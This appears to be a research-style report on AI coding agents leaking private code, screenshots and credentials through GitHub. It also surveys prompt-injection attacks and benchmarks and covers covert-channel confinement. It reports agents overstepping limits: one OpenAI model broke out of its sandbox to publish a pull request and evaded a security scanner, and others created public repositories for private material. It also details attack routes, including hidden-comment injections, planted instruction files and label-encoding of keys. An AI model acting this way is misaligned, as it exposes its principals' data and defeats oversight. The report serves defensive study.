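Anyone on the internet can open the pictures, but the pull request stays private and looks as the reviewers expected, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

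Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab with Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5 model. The task was to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and show the result. The agent created a public repository called pr-assets and put two screenshots in it. It said this was because "GitHub cannot render images from a private repo in a PR description". Another reason was that it was trying to keep everything except the game's one web page out of the project's repository.

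The agent therefore knew that the project was private and that the new repository was public. It chose a public one because GitHub could load the pictures without logging in. In its stated reasoning, the agent never considers whether pictures of a private project might also be private. Glow's own explanation is that the agents didn't consider the security implications. If so, telling an agent which repositories are public would not be enough to prevent this kind of leak, since this agent had that information and used it to get the pictures to load.

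The agent could also have created a private repository for the screenshots and shared it with the reviewers. GitHub's guide to formatting comments describes a link format that displays images from another private repository to anyone who can read that repository.

The agent's links to the pictures used the hash of a specific commit. They would still work if the developer later deleted the files with an ordinary commit, for the same reasons that other leaked commits are hard to remove.

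### What the screenshots showed

In one of the worst examples, a developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records to a public repository under the developer's account. The screenshots were still there when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

At a financial services firm, the pictures showed an internal console for managing the firm's money and a dollar withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. Two screen recordings showed the console step by step. Someone reading the private source code would have learned how the withdrawal screen worked, but not necessarily who the client was, because a running program can display data that isn't in its repository.

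In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, outside the employer's GitHub organisation. Glow therefore advises listing the people who commit to the private repositories and checking their personal accounts, including those of people who have left. It also suggests checking releases and gists, and warns against relying on scanners because they read text, not pictures.

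### gitshot and a shared skill

Some agents had a ready-made tool for the workaround. Developers at around a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, a small open-source program that uploads a picture and returns a link for use on GitHub. The README by vipulgupta2048 describes gitshot as "agent-first" and as a fix for a gap that users had complained about since 2020. Glow found over 100 public accounts leaking internal work this way. At one payments company, four employees each had their own gitshot repository.

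The pictures go under a tag, a named marker in a repository's history, called _gitshot. Anyone who knows the name can download them.

At a software vendor, agents serving several engineers began using the workaround to publish review screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, which is a set of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They then applied it to every development ticket. Together they uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, and written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

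Once the mistake was in the skill, other agents could repeat it just by following the instructions. An agent that would otherwise have asked before creating a public repository might not ask if a written team procedure told it to create one. Correcting one agent also doesn't change the saved instructions that the others use.

### How far can outsiders check Glow's account?

All the counts come from Glow, which sells security products. These include the controls it recommends, according to Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an article written by AI. Glow therefore has a commercial interest in making the problem look large and in blaming agents for it. The trade press repeated Glow's counts, for example in Markovic's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). Glow named none of the organisations, so outsiders can't ask them what happened.

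The lab test is the easiest part to check, because anyone with the same model and an older version of gh can repeat it. It shows that a current agent can respond to an ordinary request by creating a public repository. Glow reports only one such run, which is too few to show how often this happens. The 13,000 images don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many times developers asked for screenshots and got them safely.

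Glow's claim that agents made the uploads is harder to check. An agent using a developer's login appears on GitHub as the developer, so the account name can't show which of them uploaded a picture. Some agents sign their commits, which might help, but Glow gives no method for separating agents' uploads from people's. It says every case it investigated began with a developer asking an agent to prove that a visual change worked, but doesn't explain how it established this for hundreds of organisations.

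This problem is clearest in the gitshot cases. Pipeline Mag notes that gitshot's README warns users that the image repository "is created as public by default" and tells them not to upload internal dashboards. On this view, a developer who installs the program has chosen public hosting, and the agent only carries out that choice. Glow counters that at "several large organizations" the agent found the program itself. But "several" leaves most of the gitshot cases unexplained, since they involve about 100 organisations, a third of those affected.

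This objection affects how much to blame the agents' judgement, but the private pictures still became public. A developer who installs gitshot for an open-source project may not think about it again when an agent uses it on their employer's code. Even if people chose the tool in every gitshot case, the objection would not apply to around two-thirds of the affected organisations.

On 1 September, four weeks before Glow published, GitHub (2026) added the missing upload feature in version 2.99.0 of gh. Users and agents can now attach pictures to issues, pull requests and comments from the command line. The feature is available on every plan, but not on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. The release also doesn't change skills that already contain the old workaround. Pipeline Mag found one developer updating an agent's instructions to use the new feature four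 weeks after its release. Nobody has measured whether the leaks have declined.

### A public gist at Anthropic

Claude Mythos Preview made a similar mistake when it posted internal technical material as a public gist, according to its 2026 system card (Anthropic's report on the model's tests and observed behaviour).

As with PixelLeak, the action is common. Programmers often use gists to show each other files, and an agent trained on their work will have seen many examples. Creating a gist takes a single command, and the agent doesn't have to choose a repository or get a reviewer's approval.

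Anthropic reported this case itself, so we know that an agent, rather than a person, created the gist. One incident can't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that it can happen even to developers who know AI models well.

### OpenAI's pull request on the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT case, the agent was told explicitly where to publish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better way to reduce the learning rate (how much the small model changes at each step) towards the end of training, and called the method PowerCool.

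OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

But the agent first had to get out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. It spent about an hour finding a weakness, then used that weakness to reach GitHub. Following the wrong instruction about where to post was one error, and treating a security barrier as an obstacle to the task was another.

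OpenAI adds that earlier models had given up on the pull request when they couldn't get past the sandbox. This suggests that they, too, had tried to follow the contest's instructions, and that the sandbox had hidden the mistake. The leak happened when a more persistent model made the same mistake.

Forgetting may have contributed. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to do better. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model forgot the Slack instruction in this case or gave the contest's rules priority over it.

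OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. When the AI company Prime Intellect tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the speedrun, the model also found the pull request, used PowerCool and credited it. OpenAI lost control of a training technique rather than a customer's records, and the contest benefited, but a firm that leaked its pricing rules this way would have as little chance of making them private again.

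OpenAI also reports that the model deliberately got around a security scanner during a different task. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI did not say what share they caught. It judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

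### Credentials in public repositories

The agents in the cases above published the private material itself. An agent can also publish a key to private material stored somewhere else.

Together AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed such a case on 21 November 2026. One of its coding agents committed a credential to xorl, a public company repository it was working on. The credential gave access to a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The private repository held samples of customers' prompts that Together AI had collected for testing, mostly on four days in June and July.

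Together AI's automated scanning detected the credential, and the company reverted the commit. By then an outsider had used the credential to download the samples. The outsider searched them for more credentials and tried the ones they found. Five of those were decoys that the security firm Dragos had planted by sending prompts to AI services, as part of an experiment to see where prompts end up. Together AI was still checking whether the samples also contained real credentials or sensitive personal information.

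The scan found the credential too late. Reverting a commit leaves its contents in the repository's history, so only cancelling the credential makes it useless. Together AI now checks all pull requests for credentials and is moving to credentials with narrower permissions or shorter lifetimes. It has also changed how it uses coding agents and stopped retaining new customers' data by default.

This looks more like an ordinary mistake than PixelLeak does, because the agent accidentally committed a key, as programmers have done for years. But the key exposed prompts that were unrelated to xorl and weren't stored on GitHub. Limiting the agent to a single public repository would not have protected the prompts if the key was already available to it there.

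OpenAI has reported a case of its own, in which an agent published a researcher's token in openai/codex, the public repository for its Codex coding agent. Other agents can find and use an exposed token. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, an OpenAI model reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible, according to OpenAI (2026). The models ran with deliberately reduced safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

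Sometimes the agent's own settings contain the secret. As a safety feature, Claude Code can ask before it runs a command. If the user tells it not to ask again, it saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password in the command. Committing that file to a public repository publishes the password. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets exposed this way. The agent didn't necessarily choose to publish them, since a person may have committed the file.

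### Why defences against prompt injection would not have helped

The developers' requests for screenshots contained no hostile instructions for a detector to find. The NanoGPT contest's request for a pull request was equally harmless. Pull requests were the normal way to enter, and thousands of public projects ask for contributions in the same words.

Filtering text by author would not have helped either. In the PixelLeak cases, the request came from the developer, whom the agent was supposed to obey. The software vendor's skill came from agents working for its own engineers, so a filter that accepts text from colleagues would have accepted the skill and helped it spread.

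As in the earlier example of an accidental leak from acme/billing, neither Meta's Rule of Two nor a firewall that allows connections to GitHub would have kept the screenshots private.

The NanoGPT case is a partial exception. Developers train models to put the user's instructions ahead of any they find in files or on web pages, mainly to defend against attackers. A model that did this reliably would have posted PowerCool only to Slack. The same training would not have stopped the Minesweeper agent, because its user had asked for screenshots without saying where to put them.

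## How often do attacks through repository text make agents leak?

The Invariant and GitLost demonstrations show that a stranger's issue can make an agent publish private text. But each describes a success that the researchers set out to produce, so neither shows how often such attacks succeed. Several groups have now measured this by repeating attacks under fixed conditions and counting the failures too, although most measured the theft of credentials rather than code.

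### GitInject: attacks on real workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents running in real GitHub Actions workflows. The researchers' software created a new public repository for each run, installed a workflow, and opened a pull request or issue containing the attack. In most cases it then checked through GitHub's API what the agent had done. The team tried 11 attacks on workflows for the coding agents Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so there were 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of them succeeded with at least one model.

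Nine of the 15 leaked nothing, because they misled a code review or ran up the owner's AI bill. The attacks that tried to get private information out had these results:

| Aim | Where the attacker put the instructions | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | An instruction file added by a pull request | 4 of 4 |
| Steal a credential | A pull request's description | 1 of 3 |
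| Steal a credential | An issue | 0 of 3 |
| List the owner's private repositories | An issue | 1 of 3 |

Attacks worked better through pull requests than through issues, mainly because pull requests can carry files. Coding agents take standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which a project's maintainers normally write. When a workflow copies a pull request's contents onto its machine, it also copies the attacker's version of such a file, and the agent's software loads it as if the maintainers had written it. Stealing credentials this way worked on seven of the nine models, while stealing them through a pull request's description worked only on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

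Isbarov and colleagues delivered identical instructions through the file and through the description to check that the file made the difference. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the attack worked only through the file. The two models that resisted the file were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest ones tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's newest tested model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the file's instructions every time.

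The successful issue attack is the closest of these to a leak of private code. Anyone could start the Cline workflow by mentioning the agent in a comment. In all five runs, the agent posted a list of the owner's private repositories where anyone who could read the issue could see it. The same agent, running the same model, never posted its token when another issue asked for it. A request for a list of repositories looks more like ordinary work than a request for a token, so an agent that refuses to reveal credentials may still reveal other private information.

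The team ran each combination only five times per model, and on GitHub every attack worked either all five times or never. An attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The team also changed the Gemini workflow's trigger so that pull requests from outsiders could reach the repository's secrets, an option that carries a security warning in Google's documentation. One of the two Gemini credential thefts depended on that change. All the attacks assume that the agent starts without a maintainer's approval.

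Whether an attack works can also depend on the host. When the team tried two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, the one that used the instruction file worked in every run on both. The other, which tried to steal a token through a pull request's description, failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five runs on Hugging Face.

One line of configuration prevents some of the attacks. The step that copies the repository onto the machine normally leaves the workflow's token in a settings file, and the added line stops it from doing so. This reduced the number of successful pull request attacks from nine to six, and the agents still completed all five ordinary review tasks. Refusing to run the agent for outsiders stopped all nine, but it also denied automated review to legitimate contributors.

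A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action. This shows that such agents are common, but it doesn't show how many run on strangers' pull requests with settings like those tested.

### How many attacks are on GitHub already?

Nakibly and Babo looked for attacks that people had actually posted. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added about 48 million other items from GH Archive, including comments and some older issues and pull requests. They then searched for text hidden in HTML comments.

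About 4.9 million items contained such text. Two AI models picked out those that seemed to address an AI agent, and 60% of these were text that GitHub had copied from a project's own template. The researchers checked the rest by hand and were left with 2,281 items in 435 repositories, or about 16 per million.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
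| Steer what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| Restrict outside agents, or make them identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Most of this text is therefore harmless, and project insiders wrote 94% of the coordination notes. About one in 3.3 million items is an attack. One account posted 11 of the attacks in its own repositories, as bait for agents that came to fix the issue. Thirty others were in repositories the poster did not own, and 29 of those came from accounts with no role in the project. Across all the attacks whose author still had an account, the median account age was 2.8 years, so most were not throwaway accounts. Some may have belonged to security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran.

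Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets, mostly credentials available to the agent. Sixteen tried to use the agent for something else, such as promoting the attacker's repositories, and eight tried to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request. Almost half targeted projects run by large technology companies. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

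Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, the entry point that worked least well in GitInject. The search did not cover instruction files, which worked better, so attackers may be using them too. It also left out private repositories and any attack written in visible text, as the Invariant and GitLost issues were, so the true rate is at least one in 3.3 million.

The researchers also tested the 43 attacks on five recent models, which played the targeted agents and used simulated tools. Four of the models followed none of the attacks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight (19%), four of which were attempts to steal secrets. Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, so a project might choose a model like it to run on every new issue. It followed none of the attacks when the hidden comments were removed.

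In 22 of the 43 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the attack by giving no answer at all, so it did not do the legitimate task either. Each model produced only one response per attack, so the tests could miss a theft that needs several steps.

### Benchmarks set on a code host

A benchmark that simulates the host can test many more combinations. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines 60 tasks with planted instructions to make 560 tests, 180 of which involve managing GitHub repositories. *PI-Hunter* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes the GitHub material involved as issue comments and repository lists.

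Across all 560 tests, a standard attack succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-4o, 5.0% against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written for each scenario raised the rate only to 5.6% for GPT-5.1 and 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues caution that their attacks are weak against the newest models.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent has stopped working. GPT-5.1 completed 75% of the GitHub tasks with no attack or defence, but only 5% with ProtectAI, a filter that tries to detect planted instructions. The filter could not distinguish attacks from helpful instructions, such as a notice that the agent must resolve a conflict before it pushes.

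In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that plans each test based on how far the previous one got. In AgentDyn's GitHub environment, between 18% and 44% of its tests succeeded against agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, depending on which model ran the attacker and how the agent was built. Three other attack methods had a 0.0% success rate on AgentDyn against the same model.

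The comparison somewhat favors ASPIRE, because it also writes the user's innocent request, while the other methods used fixed requests. A stranger on GitHub cannot choose what a maintainer asks an agent to do. But a triage workflow in a public repository uses the same published instructions every time, so an attacker can read them and tailor an issue to them.

In one successful test, the agent registered the attacker's access key, supposedly to set up a machine for automated builds. The key gave the attacker access to all the user's private repositories. On a real host, the attacker could then copy the code directly, without the agent posting any of it.

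The program around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports on attacks planted in a repository's files. When the attack was in a test file and the user asked the agent to run the tests, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex with GPT-5.4 and 11.8% of the time in OpenCode, another coding agent, with the same model. A rate published for a model alone could therefore be far from the rate for a particular product.

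Simulations can also miss attacks that work on real machines. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 matched tests live and in simulation, and the attack succeeded in 14 of the live tests. AgentDojo, the benchmark that AgentDyn extends, identified four of those 14, and two other simulators identified none. The simulated machines lacked details such as the settings file that holds the token.

### Rates in system cards

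Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results in its system cards. In coding tests, attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, a version of the same model as Fable 5, had the best result up to then on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

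In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. The later and higher figure for Opus 4.8 may only mean that Anthropic had made its test harder. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, and they do not specifically measure whether an agent publishes private code. The results also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September.

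### What happens after 1,000 attempts?

Even a very low rate matters if attackers can keep trying. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.999, so the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again. GitInject's all-or-nothing results on GitHub fit this pattern. In the extreme case, one agent in 1,000 always obeys the attack and the others never do. The average success rate is still one in 1,000, but 1,000 attempts on a single randomly chosen agent would have only a 0.1% chance of success. The attacker would do much better to try many different projects.

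VentureBeat reports figures for attacks on Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, that chance would have reached about 98% after only 20, so some of the test situations were evidently much harder to attack than others.

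An attacker can learn from each failure, as ASPIRE does, which makes later attempts more likely to work. But a maintainer may notice the first few strange issues and block the attacker's account.

### Why these rates don't show how often code leaks

Attack success rates measure how often an attack works once it has reached an agent. The rate of leaks in daily use also depends on how often people attack, whether the agent can read anything private, and whether it can write where outsiders can see. Nobody has measured these together. The figures also exclude accidental leaks, such as the PixelLeak screenshots, because those involve no attack.

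Most of the tests also target credentials, which models may have learned to protect. GitLost targeted a README, which agents routinely read in their normal work. A low rate of token theft is therefore weak evidence that an agent would not leak private source code.

The figures also go out of date quickly, and newer results can be lower or higher. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, surveyed 78 earlier studies and reported success rates above 85% for attacks that adapt to the defences. They searched only for work published in 2024 and 2025, so that figure is weak evidence about the latest models. VeriGrey, one of the methods that He and colleagues compared with ASPIRE, succeeded in 71% of GitHub tests against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash was zero across all of AgentDyn, but ASPIRE found attacks that worked on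 that model.

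## Why can these routes not simply be closed?

Low attack rates still leave some leaks, and the PixelLeak agents published screenshots even though nobody attacked them. A firm might therefore prefer to stop its agent from publishing at all. Some routes are easy to close. Acme's agent can fix the tax-rounding bug without posting a gist, creating a repository or pushing to an unfamiliar server, so Acme can forbid all three. Pull requests, comments and pushes to familiar servers are harder to forbid, because the agent delivers its work through them.

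The argument that nobody can close these remaining routes goes like this:

1. A coding agent's job is to push code and explain it in pull requests and comments.
2. Those actions carry arbitrary text. A source file or a comment can contain almost anything, including a copy of another file.
3. A useful write and a leak can therefore use the same host, the same interface and the same token.
4. A control that checks only the host, interface and token must allow both or block both.

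On acme/web, for instance, the agent might tell the customer that the checkout page rounded the tax too early, or it might say that and also paste in the private rounding function. Either way, GitHub receives one request to add a comment to an issue.

### Why a network allowlist lets the leak through

Copilot's firewall uses a network allowlist, which is a list of the internet addresses that a program may contact. According to GitHub, the firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to interact with GitHub, and by default it also allows sites from which programmers download libraries. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published part of the list in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*. That part included github.com, without which the agent could not push its work.

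Administrators can also add entries narrower than a whole domain, such as one project's path on a server. If the firewall had no broader entry for GitHub, an entry for acme/web would stop the agent from pushing to a stranger's repository. But acme/web is public, and the entry would still let the agent push private code there.

Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration. Its sandbox for Claude Code checks the name of the host a command tries to reach, but by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it doesn't examine the contents. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, gives a similar warning about github.com because users can post their own material there. Yet the ready-made "Balanced" setting in Docker's *Policies* allows code hosts, presumably because most coding agents would be of little use without them. In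 its guide to sandbox types, Anthropic says that any approach that permits outgoing network traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read.

A firm can install its own proxy to decrypt the traffic and inspect the repository name and text in each request. But to check that text, the firm needs some way to tell what is private.

Engineers could fix the other gaps in these tools, but the allowlist would still have to admit the code host. Copilot's firewall covers programs that the agent starts from its command shell, but not MCP servers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and also covers only shell commands. On a Mac, gh can fail inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside, where it can create public repositories and gists with the developer's full access and stored login.

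### Comment and Control: a leak by ordinary push

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, Liu and Zhong, 2026) demonstrated a leak through an allowed host. The researchers attacked three agents that run on GitHub Actions, and the attack on Copilot is the clearest case. The attacker posted an issue that looked harmless but contained instructions hidden from human readers. Someone at the project then had to assign the issue to Copilot.

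Copilot did the work and opened a pull request, as it does for any assigned issue. The pull request added a 158 KB text file containing four credentials in disguised form. The attacker could download the file and recover them. GitHub's other safeguards for the credentials also failed.

The firewall did not block the data because it left in a regular Git push to GitHub, which Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* also describes as an allowed channel. A rule that blocked the push would have stopped Copilot from delivering any work. Techzine adds that GitHub's plans for Actions, published in March, include a firewall for outgoing connections and tighter limits on which secrets each job receives. The limits would leave fewer secrets to steal, but the new firewall would have the same problem as Copilot's if it had to let agents push to GitHub.

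The other two agents, from Anthropic and Google, leaked keys in comments. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic responded by blocking one command and Google by adding protective wording to its agent's instructions. Neither company stopped its agent from commenting, which is how a review agent reports its findings.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that posed no significant risk. It later reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". GitHub was describing how the agent could get at credentials on its own machine, and said it was looking for ways to restrict that. It did not say that the push was impossible to control.

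The researchers stole credentials, not source code, and they report successes but no success rate. Still, an agent that can push a 158 KB file of disguised text can push the same amount of source code, if it has access to any. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly 4,000 lines.

### Separate tokens and fixed destinations

The third step in the argument is the easiest to dispute, because a host can give the agent fewer ways to write and keep the token away from it. The safe-outputs system in Agentic Workflows already does this, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes it in full. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy that holds the token for Claude Code on the web also checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the branch set up for the task.

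These designs close many routes. If Acme's agent had no other credential, it could not push acme/billing to an unfamiliar server or create a public repository for screenshots. The designs also weaken the claim that an agent can always leak code with its own token, since the agent no longer has one.

The component that holds the token still publishes what the agent wrote. GitLost worked this way, through a comment that the maintainer had allowed. GitHub accepted that an agent with no secrets and vetted writes could still "transform repository data" in unintended ways. It responded by logging activity at every boundary, reasoning that wherever it can observe communication, it can later add a rule to control it. This leaves room for further controls, though such a rule would have to consider more than the destination.

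### How much private code fits in a comment?

This matters more because the permitted write can be large. GitHub stores up to 262,144 bytes for a comment or pull request description, according to a reply to vdesjardins in the GitHub community forum thread *Maximum length for the comment body in issues and PR*. That is enough for 65,536 characters at four bytes each, the most a character can take, and GitHub's error message for an overlong comment gives the same maximum. The limit is the same on the website and through the API.

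Eight comments therefore hold

8 × 65,536 = 524,288 characters,

or about 13,000 lines of source at 40 characters a line. Acme's whole billing system might fit.

Posting them would take less than a minute. According to *Rate limits for the REST API*, GitHub generally allows up to 80 content-creating requests a minute and up to 500 an hour. At 500 full-length comments an hour, an agent could publish nearly 33 million characters. Some operations have lower limits, and GitHub can change any limit without notice, but the limits would have to be far lower to protect a project of ordinary size.

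A maintainer can set a much stricter limit, such as one comment per run. But one comment can still hold about 1,600 lines, which is probably more than enough for Acme's pricing rules. A single push can carry even more, including a repository's whole history.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Acme could restrict the form of the output as well as the number of writes. Suppose its triage agent can only give each new issue one of eight labels, such as "bug" or "question". The agent can no longer paste in a file, but can it still leak anything?

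A version of this question predates language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants it to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem and pointed out that wrong answers reveal a program that does its job badly, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

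One of Lampson's examples is the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so the program can hide information in it, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount. If the customer insists on a simple form of bill, the program can hide only "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Preventing the leak entirely takes much more drastic measures.

Acme's labels are like the simplified bill. A choice among eight labels can convey three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This is plenty for someone patient who wants a cryptographic key, and almost useless for someone who wants a codebase:

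| What the agent may publish | Most it can convey per write | Writes needed for a 128-bit key | Writes needed for 500,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment | 65,536 characters | 1 | 8 |
| One of eight labels | 3 bits | 43 | About 1.3 million |
| "Valid" or "not valid" | 1 bit | 128 | 4 million |

The last column is based on eight bits per character. Compressing the code first would reduce the number of labels severalfold, but would still leave hundreds of thousands. At GitHub's limit of 500 writes an hour, 43 labels would take about five minutes and 1.3 million almost four months.

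These are upper limits. To approach them, an attacker would have to get the agent to encode the key correctly across 43 issues without any maintainer questioning the strange labels. Other short secrets, such as the salary and relocation plan in Invariant's demonstration, would also fit in a small number of labels.

An agent that leaks something by accident publishes it unencoded, for example by pasting in a function or uploading a picture. A triage agent that can only apply labels is therefore very unlikely to leak code by accident, though it could in theory leak a key on purpose by encoding it in its choice of labels.

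Lampson also proposed remedies. The simplest is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". A more useful one is masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. This can work for a bill if the vendor publishes its prices and the customer calculates the amount.

Acme could mask its agent's comments by having the agent post a prewritten acknowledgement. Acme couldn't do this for an explanation of a bug, because it needs the agent to work out what the explanation should say.

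Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson was more hopeful about channels like the bill. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that designers could close these legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. He thought closing covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, would reduce efficiency more. One example is the program's effect on the computer's speed, which another program can measure. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such a channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs doesn't necessarily remove it.

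For a coding agent, the legitimate channel is mostly the harder one to close. Acme could worry about what the timing of the agent's replies reveals, but anyone who can get the agent to paste a file into a comment doesn't need to use timing. A bill's format can be fixed in advance without any loss to the customer, because the bill is incidental to the service. The comment or code is what Acme wants from the agent, so a tighter format makes it less useful.

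### Which tasks need both private reading and public writing?

The argument so far has assumed an agent that can read private material and write in public. Guan makes this assumption explicit, arguing that the agent's job requires it both to hold secrets and to read strangers' text, and that these requirements conflict. Whether they conflict depends on the task, though, and Guan's own advice allows for this. An agent that summarises issues does not need a token that can write, and one that reviews code may not need a command shell.

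| Task at Acme | Needs to read private code? | Needs to write in public? |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy up the code in acme/billing | Yes | No |
| Fix the page layout in acme/web | No | Yes |
| Announce on acme/web that the tax bug is fixed | No, if someone else has fixed it | Yes |
| Explain on acme/web what caused the tax bug | Yes | Yes |
| Move a general-purpose function from acme/billing to acme/web | Yes | Yes |

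An agent that tidies up acme/billing shows its work only to colleagues, so Acme can block every public write without interfering with the task, for example by giving the agent a token that covers only that repository. None of the tasks behind the PixelLeak screenshots needed a public repository either, because the developers wanted to show the pictures to their own reviewers.

The agent needs no private code for the layout fix, so Acme can withhold acme/billing. Acme also has to keep credentials away from the agent. The Copilot attack took credentials from the agent's machine, and Together AI's agent published a key while working on a public repository. GitHub tries to give its workflow agents no secrets, and calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility, because coding needs compilers, scripts and much else on the machine. As a compromise, it lets the agent see the machine's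 files but mostly not change them, and puts empty folders in place of selected locations.

None of the documented leaks clearly came from a task that required the agent to both read private material and write publicly. This suggests that firms could prevent many leaks by removing access a task doesn't need, without solving the harder case of tasks that need both. That case may still be common, because researchers tend to demonstrate what is easy to set up and firms seldom disclose their own leaks.

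A firm that maintains open-source code alongside a private product does face this conflict. Acme can avoid some of it by dividing the work between two agents. One reads acme/billing, finds the rounding error and fixes it there. The other, which has never had access to acme/billing, tells the customer on acme/web that the error is fixed.

The division works only if little passes between the two agents. If the private agent writes a summary for the public agent to post, that summary can include the rounding function. Lampson's rule was that when a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that one too. Acme could restrict the handover to "fixed" or "not fixed" and a release date. The customer would then learn whether the bug was fixed but not what had caused it, which is often good enough.

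Public text that doesn't depend on the private code isn't good enough if the customer is a developer who needs to correct a year of invoices, or if Acme wants to publish the function itself. Even a short, honest explanation ("we rounded the tax on each item before adding them up") reveals something about how acme/billing works. Acme may be happy to reveal that but not the next line of the same file, and the same permission would allow both to be posted in the same issue comment.

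It is unclear how common these tasks are. Copilot's cloud agent works with one repository at a time by default, which suggests that GitHub thinks a lot of useful work fits within that limit. A firm that gives away the core of its product and sells private additions would run into the conflict far more often than a firm whose only public repository is its website.

These routes can be closed for some agents, but not for an agent that has to read private code and then write freely about it in public. No choice of host, interface or token can block a leak while allowing the explanation Acme wants, because the two differ only in what the text says and where it came from.

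## What does limiting an agent to certain repositories achieve?

An agent's repository scope is the set of repositories that its token or session lets it read or write. If the scope leaves out acme/billing, the agent can't publish the pricing rules in that repository unless it finds a copy elsewhere. This holds no matter how a stranger words an issue or how badly the agent judges who can see its work. GitLost, for example, depended on a token that gave the agent access to private repositories its task didn't require.

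Enforcing the limit is harder, because GitHub's tokens vary widely in which repositories they cover, and an agent often has access to more than one credential.

### Which permissions allow a leak?

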